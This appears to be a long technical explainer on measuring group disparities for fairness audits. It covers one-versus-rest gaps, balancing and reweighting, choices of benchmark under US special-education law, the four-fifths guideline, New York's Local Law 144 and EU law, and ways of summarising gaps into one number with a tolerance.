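A model trained on a dataset with zero gaps can still make predictions with nonzero gaps. Suppose a lender approved 40 of 100 applicants in each of two categories, so the dataset gap is zero. In the first category, the records include a repayment history that perfectly separates the approved applicants from the others. In the second, that history is missing, so the model's best estimate is a 40% chance of approval for every applicant. If the lender now approves applicants whose estimated chance exceeds 50%, it approves 40% of the first category and nobody in the second. The average estimate is 40% in both categories, but only the first has individual estimates above the cut-off.

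Researchers use "balanced" in more than one sense, which complicates the evidence. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) balanced the representation of groups in a set of face images and found smaller racial disparities in the resulting classifier. But equal numbers of people don't imply equal outcome rates. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, illustrate the difference with a firm that hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women. Every one-versus-rest gap is zero, yet the dataset is biased by their measure because the four combinations of gender and outcome have different counts.

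In a classic experiment, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) took photographs labelled with activities and removed images until each activity appeared equally often with men and with women. They then trained a separate model to guess the person's gender from either the true activity labels or the outputs of an activity-recognition model. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

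| Gender guessed correctly from | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| True activity labels | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Outputs of the recognition model | 76.9% | 74.8% |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but almost none from the outputs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. If children often appear in cooking scenes, for example, a model may associate children with cooking. Since children appear more often with women, it may then predict cooking too often for women. However, the second model received the recognition model's raw scores, which carry more information than yes/no labels. The experiment therefore measured traces of gender in the outputs, which is a broader measure than a gap in outcome rates.

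More recent work supports the explanation but suggests that the effect can be small. Tokas and colleagues trained models on balanced photographs to predict gender, then gradually covered the person in the image. As they did so, one model relied more on unlabelled objects such as skis. The bias it added rose from 0.02 to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, while two older measures, which assume that balanced data contain no bias, stayed at zero. When they measured gender's influence on predicted activities instead, all nine models added some bias, but never more than about 0.003.

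Balancing can also work well. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained models to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, using a band of red or blue noise as the protected attribute. They tested every model on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. When colour and digit were strongly associated in training, accuracy in the worst-served group was 38%. Balancing raised it to 84% and almost eliminated the differences in error rates.

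The same treatment failed in two variations. Worst-group accuracy was 56% when a second marker in the image was also associated with the digit, and close to zero when the colour of the noise depended on both the digit and the attribute. The training labels were independent of the attribute in all these cases, so an auditor looking only at the dataset gaps could not have told the success from the failures.

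Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, provide the most direct evidence on outcome rates. They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people in two groups, for each of several combinations of group size and risk. In one, 20% of people belong to a minority in which 13.5% have a medical condition, against 10% of the majority. Before training, they gave each record the weight

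$$\frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}.$$

Each minority member with the condition has a weight of 0.79 and each majority member with it has a weight of 1.07, which makes the weighted gap in rates zero. But on new, unweighted people, the gap in predictions only fell from 4.1 to 2.1 points. When the minority had the lower rate, at 7%, the gap shrank from −3.8 to −1.7 points.

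The reason is visible in the mathematics of logistic regression, which adds up its inputs as log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Ionescu and colleagues show that the weights shift the predictions for group $g$ by

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid G=g).$$

In the first case this lowers the minority by 0.26 and raises the majority by about 0.08, narrowing the difference by about 0.34. The simulation had built in a difference of 0.70 between otherwise identical people, so about half of it remains. This happens because the formula uses only each group's overall rate, which understates the difference between comparable individuals.

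Partly closing the gap also did harm, because the difference in risk was real. Among minority members with the condition, the share that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it alone would not have revealed the harm. Ionescu and colleagues tested six types of model, and all of them missed more cases in the minority after reweighting. They add that reweighting could help if the records were wrong. For example, if doctors screen a minority less often for postpartum depression, the group's recorded rate is too low, and raising its predicted risk may correct the error.

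## Comparing with the rest, the average, the best-off group or a fixed group

The one-versus-rest gap compares a category with everyone outside it, as does a US special education rule. Other rules and toolkits compare a category with everyone, including its own members, with the best-off category, or with a category the analyst fixes in advance. Each method subtracts a different benchmark from the category's outcome rate $r_k$.

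| Comparison group | Gap for category $k$ |
|---|---|
| The rest | $r_k - r_{\text{rest}(k)}$ |
| Everyone | $r_k - r$ |
| The best-off category | $r_k - \max_j r_j$ |
| A fixed category $f$ | $r_k - r_f$ |

The next table applies all four comparisons to the invented loan data with seven religions. The overall rate is 48.3%, Jains are the best-off category at 60%, and the fixed category is Hindus, the largest group, at 50%. The gaps are in percentage points.

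| Category | Outcome rate | The rest | Everyone | Best-off (Jain) | Fixed (Hindu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 50% | +4.3 | +1.7 | −10 | 0 |
| Muslim | 40% | −10.4 | −8.3 | −20 | −10 |
| Christian | 55% | +7.3 | +6.7 | −5 | +5 |
| Sikh | 50% | +1.8 | +1.7 | −10 | 0 |
| Buddhist | 45% | −3.4 | −3.3 | −15 | −5 |
| Jain | 60% | +11.9 | +11.7 | 0 | +10 |
| Other | 35% | −13.4 | −13.3 | −25 | −15 |

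If all seven religions had the same outcome rate, every gap in the table would be zero. Conversely, if every gap in any one column were zero, all seven rates would be equal. The previous section proved this for comparisons with the rest, and it holds for the last three columns because each compares every category with a single benchmark. The choice of comparison group therefore never affects whether a dataset satisfies demographic parity.

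The choice of benchmark affects both how a report describes unequal rates and which categories an auditor flags. Hindus are 4.3 points ahead of the rest but 10 points behind the best-off category. If an auditor flags any category whose rate is below 80% of the benchmark, only three categories are flagged under any of the four methods.

| Rate divided by that of | The rest | Everyone | Best-off (Jain) | Fixed (Hindu) |
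|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Buddhist | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Other | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The auditor flags Muslims and "Other" when comparing each group with the rest, all three categories when comparing with the best-off group, and only "Other" when comparing with everyone or with Hindus. Muslims are exactly at the threshold in the Hindu column, and one fewer approval would put them below it.

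### The rest: US special education

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the federal law on special education, requires states to look for "significant disproportionality" by race in their school districts. A district might class children of one race as disabled, or suspend them, much more often than other children. The Act doesn't define the term, and K-12 Dive, a news site about schools, reports that a federal audit in 2013 found that states calculated it in widely different ways.

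A 2016 regulation, 34 CFR 300.647 (eCFR, *Determining significant disproportionality*), introduced a standard method that compares each racial or ethnic group with the children in all the other groups. There are seven groups: Hispanic children of any race and, among non-Hispanic children only, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, White, and two or more races. Each child belongs to exactly one group, so the comparison group is always well defined.

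The regulation calls an outcome rate a "risk" and divides a group's risk by the risk for all other children, so its risk ratio is the one-versus-rest ratio $\rho_k$. The U.S. Department of Education's *IDEA Part B Regulations Significant Disproportionality (Equity in IDEA)* (2017) gives the example of a district where 40 of 200 Hispanic children (20%) and 200 of the 2,000 other children (10%) have an identified disability. The risk ratio is 2.0, and the one-versus-rest gap is 10 percentage points.

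For placement and discipline, the state calculates rates among children with disabilities only. In the same district, 30 of the 40 Hispanic children with disabilities spend less than 40% of the day in a regular class, as do 150 of the 200 other children with disabilities. Both rates are 75%, so the ratio is 1.0. If the state had divided by all enrolled children, the rates would have been 15% and 7.5%, and the disparity in identification would also have appeared as a disparity in placement.

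A state calculates ratios for 14 outcomes: disability in general, six particular impairments, two kinds of placement and five kinds of discipline. With seven groups, a district can have as many as 98 ratios. After taking advice from parents, schools and others, the state sets the threshold above which a ratio is significant. In the department's example, a threshold of 2.5 would not flag the district for its Hispanic children, but would flag it if another group had a ratio of 4.0.

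The department allows thresholds to differ between outcomes but not between racial groups, because it thought different thresholds by race would probably be unconstitutional. Varying thresholds by outcome makes mathematical sense. If half of the rest experience an outcome, no group's ratio can exceed 2.0, so no group could reach a threshold of 2.5. For a rare impairment, rates of 0.5% and 0.2% give a ratio of 2.5, although the gap is only 0.3 percentage points. States may calculate differences for their own information, but the department does not let them use differences instead of ratios to decide which districts to flag.

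The state sets a minimum cell size, the number of children in a group who experience the outcome, and a minimum n-size, the total number of children in the group. The federal government presumes that a minimum cell size of up to 10 and a minimum n-size of up to 30 are reasonable. If a group falls below either minimum, the state can skip its ratio, but those children still count in the rest for every other group.

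If the rest is too small, the state calculates an "alternate risk ratio", which compares the group with all children outside it in the state, rather than only those in the district. Suppose a district has 200 Hispanic children, 40 of whom (20%) have an identified disability, and only 20 other children. If the rate for non-Hispanic children in the state is 12%, the alternate risk ratio is 20% divided by 12%, or 1.67. This avoids an unstable comparison, but the ratio reflects differences between the district and the rest of the state as well as differences between races.

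A district with significant disproportionality must reserve 15% of its main IDEA grant to address the causes. A state may require up to three consecutive years above the threshold before it flags a district, and may exempt districts that are making reasonable progress. States flagged about 5% of districts in 2020–21, according to the Council for Exceptional Children, a professional association. K-12 Dive reports that the number had doubled since 2018–19.

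The department's guidance gives three possible explanations when Black children have a high ratio for emotional disturbance. The district may be labelling Black children who don't have the condition, it may be missing children of other races who do, or the condition may really be more common among Black children. All three can produce the same ratio, because it depends on the rate among other children as much as on the rate among Black children. A high ratio therefore doesn't show who is being treated wrongly.

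Paul Morgan, a researcher at the University at Albany, told K-12 Dive that the problem is mostly that minority children with disabilities are missed. Morgan and colleagues found that, among similarly situated students, white, English-speaking children were more likely to be identified as having a disability. Daniel Losen of the National Center for Youth Law told the site that his research with colleagues had found "large and persistent" disparities, particularly in discipline. Both findings can be true, since the first compares children with similar characteristics and the second mainly concerns discipline. The risk ratio doesn't adjust for children's characteristics, so we can't use it to settle the dispute over identification.

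#### Status and enforcement in late 2026

The 2016 version of the regulation was still in force on 9 June 2026. A month later, K-12 Dive reported that the Education Department planned to propose amendments in August, but did not indicate what they would be. The duty to look for racial disparities would remain even if the regulation were repealed, because Congress wrote it into the Act. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund's *Department of Education Discipline Guidance Will Harm Disabled Students of Color*, a response to a department letter of 18 August 2026, notes that states must still identify and address significant disproportionality in discipline.

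Federal oversight may weaken even if the regulation stays. Disability Scoop's *Ed Department Plans To Scale Back IDEA Data Collection* (2025) reported a plan to stop collecting states' data on significant disproportionality, which the department used to publish each year. The department said this would reduce paperwork, and the states' own duty to track disparities would not change. When the department repeated the plan in January 2026, a group of attorneys general opposed it again in a letter published by the California Attorney General.

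In March 2026 the department proposed dropping several related measures from states' annual reports, including suspensions by race. In the California Attorney General's *Comments on Revisions to Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), 19 attorneys general replied that states must collect largely the same data anyway, so the change would save them little work and the public would lose an accessible source. If both plans took effect, states would still calculate the ratios, but outsiders would find it harder to compare results between states.

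On 3 December 2026 the department announced that it was withdrawing 118 guidance documents, many of them about inclusion for special education students, students of colour and LGBTQ+ students. *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026) reports that one of them had told schools that investigations of racial disparities were permissible under civil rights law. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal a regulation, but a state should check that the 2017 questions and answers are still current before relying on them.

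### The overall average

An analyst can also subtract the overall rate from each category's rate. The short formula for the one-versus-rest gap shows how the two methods are related:

$$r_k - r = (1 - w_k)\, g_k.$$

A category's distance from the average is smaller than its gap from the rest, because the overall rate includes the category's own records. Hindus make up 60% of the records, so their distance from the average is only 40% of their gap from the rest.

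Comparing a very large category with the overall average severely understates its gap from the rest. Suppose 95% of loan applicants belong to one category and 40% of them are approved, while 60% of the other applicants are approved. The overall approval rate is 41%, so the large category is 1 point below the average but 20 points below the rest.

Many familiar statistics use the overall average without mentioning it. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund describes a school district that suspended or expelled Black students at more than twice their rate of enrolment. Comparing a group's share of suspensions with its share of students is the same as dividing its suspension rate by the overall rate:

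$$\frac{\text{share of suspensions}}{\text{share of students}} = \frac{w_k r_k / r}{w_k} = \frac{r_k}{r}.$$

If a group makes up 20% of students and 40% of suspensions, its ratio to the average is 2.0. Its ratio to the rest is higher, at 2.67, because the other 80% of students account for only 60% of suspensions. The ratio to the average cannot exceed $1/w_k$, where $w_k$ is the group's share of students, so a group with 60% of the students can't get above 1.67 even if it receives every suspension.

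The overall average has a clear advantage over the rest because it gives every category the same benchmark. The difference between two categories' distances from the average equals the difference between their rates, so the distances rank the categories correctly. The average is also easy to explain, and including a category in its own benchmark hardly dilutes the gap when the category is small. Fairlearn offers this comparison through its `to_overall` setting, and California's community colleges used it before switching to the rest.

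### The best-off category

Comparing every category with the one that has the highest rate shows how far each falls short of the best treatment any category received. The most influential version is the four-fifths guideline, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for enforcing employment law. It generally treats a selection rate for a racial, ethnic or sex group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination, so a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

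New York City's Local Law 144 requires the same comparison for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must examine the tool within a year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each category's selection rate by the highest rate among the categories. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the fraction of each category that scores above the median. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit requirement.

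This method uses only the categories' rates, so their shares don't affect it. One disadvantaged category also can't mask another, as it can when categories are pooled. In the earlier example, A and B both have a rate of 30%, 30 points behind C.

The drawback is that the benchmark comes from a single category, which may be small. Among the seven religions, it depends on 200 Jain applicants. If the lender had approved 110 of them instead of 120, the highest rate would have been 55%, and the ratio for Buddhists would have risen from 0.75 to 0.82. Buddhists would then not have been flagged, even though no decision about a Buddhist applicant had changed. The same ten decisions about Jains would have changed the Buddhists' one-versus-rest gap by only 0.1 points.

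New York's rules partly address this problem by letting the auditor omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, if the auditor explains why and publishes the category's numbers and rate. In the loan data, the auditor could omit the ratio for "Other", the category with the lowest approval rate, but not for Jains, who make up exactly 2% of the records.

#### After Executive Order 14281

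The four-fifths guideline is part of disparate-impact law, under which an organisation can be liable for a policy that disproportionately harms a group, even unintentionally. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (quoted in McGuireWoods, *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI*, 2025).

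In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal enforcer of employment discrimination law, had withdrawn its disparate-impact guidance in 2025 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Fair housing groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in May 2026 over changes to its disparate-impact regulations for lending.

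The four-fifths guideline has therefore lost most of its force in federal enforcement, whether or not its wording changes. It may still matter in private lawsuits, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, which covers employment, in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. The order also instructs only federal agencies, so it didn't repeal Local Law 144, a city law that requires audits and publication but doesn't make a low ratio unlawful.

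The dispute is partly about what a gap can prove. The U.S. Department of Education argues that the old provisions let demographic data alone establish that a school had broken the law, even without a discriminatory policy or intent. According to ABC News, the department also claims that fear of enforcement pushed schools into racial balancing. In a letter, 60 civil rights and education organisations answered that discrimination is not always explicit and that courts have recognised the standard for decades. Critics also argued that the department had improperly skipped the usual public comment period (Education Week, 2026).

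As the two-job example showed, a gap alone is weak evidence of how a school or lender treats people. This is a reason to investigate a gap before drawing conclusions from it, but a much weaker reason to stop measuring gaps. Even the department's letter of August 2026, which forbids schools to consider race when disciplining students, applies to decisions about individuals, while the special education rule applies to counts made afterwards.

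### A fixed category

An analyst can instead choose one category in advance and compare all the others with it. In US research on race, that category is conventionally white people. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund uses this comparison when it reports that schools have suspended Black students with disabilities at roughly three times the rate of white students with disabilities. AIF360's ordinary statistical parity difference also works this way if the user names one privileged and one unprivileged category.

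The convention has practical advantages. The benchmark category stays the same when the rates change, so results are easier to compare between years. The largest category usually has the most precisely estimated rate, whereas the best-off category may have very few records. Sometimes the research question also determines which groups to compare. For example, a researcher studying whether Black defendants receive longer sentences than white defendants has no reason to pool white defendants with other non-Black defendants.

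Critics object that comparing with a fixed category treats it as normal and the others as departures from it. The fixed category never gets a gap of its own, so its disadvantages show up only indirectly, as positive gaps for other categories. Losen told K-12 Dive that some districts have found racial disproportionality in special education for white students. The special education rule calculates a ratio for white students as it does for any other group, but a table that compares everyone with white students would have no row for them.

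The choice of fixed category also lets the analyst influence the result. With Hindus as the fixed category and a cut-off of 0.8, the lender just avoids being flagged for its treatment of Muslims. If the fixed category is Christians, whose approval rate is 55%, the ratio for Muslims falls to 0.73 and the lender is flagged. If the lender chose "Other", it could truthfully report that all six remaining religions did better than the comparison group. An auditor who uses a fixed category should name it and explain the choice before seeing the rates.

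### Two objections to the rest

The strongest complaint about one-versus-rest gaps is that they don't measure distances between categories. A and B both have an outcome rate of 30%, but A's gap is −16.0 points and B's is −18.5. A's rate is also 30 points below C's, a difference nearly twice the size of A's gap.

Both results follow from writing the gap as a weighted average of pairwise differences:

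$$g_k = \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{w_j}{1 - w_k}\,(r_k - r_j).$$

A's rest consists of 350 people from B and 400 from C, so its gap is

$$\frac{350}{750} \times 0 + \frac{400}{750} \times (-30) = -16 \text{ points}.$$

C makes up 53% of A's rest but 62% of B's, so the same 30-point difference counts for more in B's gap.

The gap of −16 correctly compares A with all the other applicants. A reader would be wrong to take it as A's distance from the best-treated category, or to conclude from B's gap of −18.5 that the lender treats B worse than A. A report can prevent both mistakes by printing the outcome rates beside the gaps and using the rates whenever it compares two categories.

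The other main objection is harder to deal with. As the example of D, E and F showed, a gap can change when only the shares change. If their shares become 60%, 20% and 20%, and their outcome rates stay at 70%, 50% and 30%, the rate for everyone outside E is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 30}{0.8} = 60\%,$$

so E's gap is −10 points instead of zero. If D and F swapped shares, it would be +10.

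| Benchmark | E's gap with shares of 25, 50 and 25% | E's gap with shares of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The rest | 0 | −10 |
| Everyone | 0 | −8 |
| Best-off (D) | −20 | −20 |
| Fixed (F) | +20 | +20 |

Comparing with the overall average has the same weakness, but comparing with the best-off group or a fixed group doesn't. An auditor who compared E's gap in two successive years might conclude that the lender had begun to treat E worse, when in fact more people from D had applied. A category's gap can change sign in this way only if its rate is neither the highest nor the lowest.

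The groups' shares of the population can also determine which organisation gets flagged. Suppose two school districts each identify disabilities in 20% of children in group P, 10% in group Q and 4% in group R, and differ only in the proportion of children in each group.

| | P's share | Q's share | R's share | Rate for P | Rate of the rest | Risk ratio for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 9.25% | 2.16 |
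| District 2 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 4.75% | 4.21 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the state would flag district 2 but not district 1, even though each group's identification rate is the same in both districts.

Analysts can remove this effect by holding the shares constant. To compare two years, an auditor can recalculate this year's gaps with last year's shares. In the example of D, E and F, that would return E's gap to zero and show that the whole change came from the groups' shares of the applicants. For school districts, researchers developed the weighted risk ratio, which weights the groups in the rest by their shares of the state's children instead of the district's. It would give the two districts the same result. But the Education Department's 2017 guidance doesn't allow states to use it instead of the ordinary risk ratio when deciding which districts to flag.

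Dependence on group shares is a fault only for some questions. Someone in district 2 who wants to compare P's children with their actual schoolmates needs the ratio of 4.21, because most of those schoolmates belong to R. A state official who wants to know whether district 2 treats its children differently from district 1 needs figures that use the same group shares for both districts.

#### No category as the norm

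Defenders of comparing with the rest can reply that it requires no judgement about which category is normal, privileged or worth imitating. The auditor applies the same formula to every category, and each category belongs to the comparison group for all the others. This is an advantage when comparing religious groups in a country where different groups dominate different regions, or when a national rule covers thousands of districts with different populations. Comparing with the best-off group also avoids naming a norm, but whichever category is ahead becomes the benchmark and can never appear to be at a disadvantage.

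Pooling the other categories gives the largest ones the most weight, though, so the rest is less neutral than it looks. Hindus make up 75% of the rest for Muslims and 61% of the rest for "Other". In a dataset with a large majority, comparing a small minority with the rest mostly means comparing it with that majority. Unlike a fixed reference group, the majority gets its weight from its size rather than from the analyst's choice, and it is also compared with its own rest.

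For these reasons, comparing each category with the rest is a good default for a first check, especially when there is no defensible reason to prefer a particular benchmark. It is a poor way to rank categories or track them over time without adjusting for their shares.

### "Other persons" in EU law

EU law on indirect discrimination uses a broad comparison, similar to comparing a group with the rest. As Grazioso and colleagues summarise them, the race directive of 2000 and the employment directive of the same year, which covers religion, both require a particular disadvantage "compared with other persons". Going by that wording, a Muslim job applicant who challenges an employer's hiring rule doesn't have to show that Hindus or Christians in particular do better.

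But the phrase leaves open whether "other persons" means everyone outside the category or only those in a comparable position, such as applicants with similar qualifications, and it sets no threshold like four-fifths. Courts decide whether a disadvantage is "particular" and whether the organisation can justify it. A one-versus-rest gap fits the wording well, but a court could reasonably ask for each group's rate too, since the pool might combine one religion that the rule favours with another that it harms just as much.

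Direct discrimination uses a narrower comparison. It occurs when someone is treated less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. The other person can therefore be hypothetical, and a gap between groups doesn't show how an employer would have treated a particular applicant if the applicant's religion alone had been different.

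The definition of indirect discrimination covers practices that *would* put people at a disadvantage, so an organisation can test a practice before it harms anyone. Grazioso and colleagues see such early testing as the purpose of a fairness audit. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of certain high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but it doesn't specify how to measure them, so providers, standards bodies and courts will have to choose the comparison group.

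## Summarising the gaps in one number and setting a tolerance

A lender comparing two models across seven religions has fourteen gaps to read, seven for each model. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, point out that developers may be choosing among hundreds or thousands of models, too many to compare using tables. Developers need one number for each model, and usually a tolerance, the largest value that still counts as equal treatment. The next table applies six common summaries to the loan data with seven religions.

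| Summary | Formula | Loan data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute gap | $\max_k \lvert g_k \rvert$ | 13.4 |
| Mean absolute gap | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_k \lvert g_k \rvert$ | 7.5 |
| Share-weighted mean | $\sum_k w_k \lvert g_k \rvert$ | 5.8 |
| Widest pairwise difference | $\max_k r_k - \min_k r_k$ | 25.0 |
| Sum over pairs | $\sum_{i<j} \lvert r_i - r_j \rvert$ | 220.0 |
| Mean over pairs | the sum divided by $m(m-1)/2$ | 10.5 |

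Each summary is zero exactly when all the outcome rates are equal. But with a tolerance of 10 points, the lender passes on the mean absolute gap and the share-weighted mean and fails on the other four. A tolerance is therefore meaningless unless the report also names the summary it applies to.

The mean absolute gap is the third of four ways in which Bian and You extend demographic parity to an attribute with many values. The fourth uses all the pairs of groups. Unlike the first two, neither requires the analyst to know which group is privileged.

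In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Duong and Conrad let the user combine the pairwise differences by taking either their sum or their maximum. The maximum equals the highest rate minus the lowest, so a computer can find it in one pass through the rates. Fairlearn reports this figure as its demographic parity difference. The sum is harder to interpret because it grows with the number of categories. The lender's sum is 220 points even though its average pair is only 10.5 points apart, while three religions could never produce a sum above 200.

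For a dataset with several protected attributes, Duong and Conrad summarise the gaps first within each attribute and then across attributes, for example by taking the worse of the results for race and religion. This can miss inequality between combinations of attributes. In their example of four people, the old man and the young woman receive the favourable outcome, and the old woman and the young man don't. Both sexes and both age groups have a rate of 50%, so the score is 0, but comparing the four combinations gives the maximum score of 1.

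They also list the correlation between attribute and outcome as a possible measure, but warn that zero correlation doesn't imply independence. This is a serious problem for religion, because the correlation depends on the arbitrary number assigned to each religion. If three equally large religions have codes 1, 2 and 3 and outcome rates of 40%, 60% and 40%, the correlation is exactly zero, even though the second religion's rate is 20 points higher than the others.

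### Why the signs have to go

Every summary in the table ignores the signs of the differences. Averaging the signed gaps lets advantages cancel disadvantages, and with one natural-looking set of weights they always cancel completely. The identity derived earlier gives

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k(1-w_k)\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k(1-w_k)} = 0$$

for every dataset, however unequal. Other weights don't always give zero, but the result is no more informative. In the example with A, B and C, the plain average of the signed gaps is −1.5 points and the share-weighted average is +1.5, although C's approval rate is twice that of A and B.

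The same weights become useful once the signs are gone, because

$$\sum_k w_k(1-w_k)\,\lvert g_k \rvert = \sum_k w_k\,\lvert r_k - r \rvert.$$

This is the average distance from the overall rate, counting every person equally. It is 3.8 points in the loan data. Multiplying half of it by the 10,000 applicants gives the 189 missing approvals counted earlier.

### The largest gap is between half and all of the widest difference

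The largest one-versus-rest gap and the widest pairwise difference both describe the worst case, but the largest gap can be little more than half the widest difference. Let $D$ be the widest pairwise difference, $h$ the category with the highest rate and $l$ the category with the lowest.

The upper limit follows from the earlier result that each gap is a weighted average of the differences between one category and each of the others. None of those differences is larger than $D$, so no gap can be either. For the lower limit, the short formula gives

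$$(1-w_h)\,\lvert g_h \rvert = r_h - r, \qquad (1-w_l)\,\lvert g_l \rvert = r - r_l,$$

and adding the two equations gives

$$(1-w_h)\,\lvert g_h \rvert + (1-w_l)\,\lvert g_l \rvert = D.$$

Both multipliers on the left are below 1. If neither gap were larger than $D/2$, the left side would be smaller than $D$, which is a contradiction. So whenever the rates are unequal,

$$\frac{D}{2} < \max_k \lvert g_k \rvert \le D.$$

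The two measures are equal when all categories but one have the same rate. In the example from Fairlearn's documentation, the rates are 75%, 50% and 50%, so both measures are 25 points. The largest gap is close to half of $D$ when two small categories have rates on opposite sides of a very large category's rate.

| Category | Share | Outcome rate | Rate of the rest | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
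| First | 5% | 60% | 49.5% | +10.5 |
| Second | 90% | 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Third | 5% | 40% | 50.5% | −10.5 |

The first and third categories are 20 points apart, but the largest one-versus-rest gap is only 10.5 points, because each small category is compared almost entirely with the large one in the middle.

A dataset can therefore meet a tolerance of 5 points on every one-versus-rest gap while two of its categories are almost 10 points apart. If the rates in the table were 54.7%, 50% and 45.3%, the largest gap would be 4.9 points and the dataset would pass despite a widest difference $D$ of 9.4 points. A tolerance of $t$ guarantees only that $D \le t\,(2 - w_h - w_l)$, which is close to $2t$ when the two extreme categories are small.

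An auditor who wants no two categories to be more than 5 points apart could set the tolerance at 2.5. That is safe but too strict, since it also fails a dataset in which one category is 3 points behind and all the others are equal. Applying the 5-point tolerance directly to the widest difference is simpler.

### Two datasets that change places

The choice of summary can also determine which of two datasets looks worse. In this example, both datasets have four categories with the same shares.

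| Category | Share | Rate, first dataset | Gap | Rate, second dataset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 20% | −30.0 | 50% | +0.7 |
| Q | 38% | 50% | +1.0 | 60% | +17.3 |
| R | 30% | 50% | +0.9 | 45% | −6.1 |
| S | 30% | 50% | +0.9 | 40% | −13.3 |

In the first dataset, one tiny category does very badly and the other categories have equal results. In the second, the tiny category is close to the average, but the three large ones differ from one another.

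| Summary (points) | First dataset | Second dataset | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute gap | 30.0 | 17.3 | First |
| Widest pairwise difference | 30.0 | 20.0 | First |
| Mean over pairs | 15.0 | 10.8 | First |
| Mean absolute gap | 8.2 | 9.4 | Second |
| Share-weighted mean | 1.5 | 12.4 | Second |

The two unweighted averages disagree because they count P differently. P belongs to three of the six pairs, so its low rate affects half of the pairwise differences despite its tiny share. In the mean absolute gap, only one of the four gaps is P's own, and P is too small a part of the rest to affect the other three much. The share-weighted mean gives P's large gap a weight of only 2%, so that gap barely affects the result.

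With 10,000 applicants, P would have 59 fewer approvals in the first dataset than if it were approved at the overall rate. In the second, R and S together would have 408 fewer. A formula can't be used to decide which is worse, because the first lender has done more harm to each person affected, while the second has affected far more people.

### Worst case or average

Using the largest gap means that good results for some categories can't make up for bad results for another. After conversations with legal experts, Žliobaitė (2015) recommends in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* reporting the maximum of all the comparisons, and offers a sum weighted by group size as the alternative. The maximum fits the way people complain about discrimination, since a lender's fair treatment of Sikhs does not remedy its unfair treatment of a Muslim applicant.

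Averages also become less sensitive as categories are added. Suppose $m$ categories of equal size have the same rate, except for one whose rate is $d$ points lower. The mean absolute gap and the mean over pairs are both $2d/m$. A 30-point disadvantage gives an average of 15 points with four categories but only 1.5 with 40, which would pass almost any tolerance. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022), which compares error rates across many groups, gives this as a reason to report the maximum alongside the average.

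An analyst can lower an unweighted average of the gaps without changing any decisions. In the first dataset, splitting Q into two halves that each have a rate of 50% reduces the mean absolute gap from 8.2 to 6.6 points, while the largest gap stays at 30 points.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, since it uses only the largest difference. Rates of 20%, 50%, 50% and 50% have the same maximum difference as rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, although the first set has one outlier and the second is unequal throughout. The averages over pairs are also close, at 15.0 and 16.7 points. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* therefore adds a third measure, the variance of the pairwise differences, which is higher for the set with the outlier (225 squared points, compared with 56).

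Lum and colleagues prefer the variance of the rates themselves, mainly because it is the easiest summary to correct for the way small samples exaggerate disparities. But the variance can look misleadingly small. In one of their simulations, 100 groups have rates spread evenly from 10% to 90%, and the variance is 0.055, which a reader could easily take for near-equality. The square root, about 23 percentage points, gives a better idea of the spread.

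An average is often more practical for training a model. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) penalises a model during training for the mean absolute difference over all pairs of groups. The widest difference depends only on the two extreme groups, so a penalty based on it does not reward bringing the others closer together. But training can reduce an average by improving several easy groups without improving the worst one, so a developer who trains with an average should still check the widest difference afterwards.

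For an audit, the largest gap or the widest difference is the better main figure, as long as the report names the categories responsible and gives their sizes. The number of missing approvals is a useful second figure because it shows how many people the disparity affects.

### Where tolerances come from

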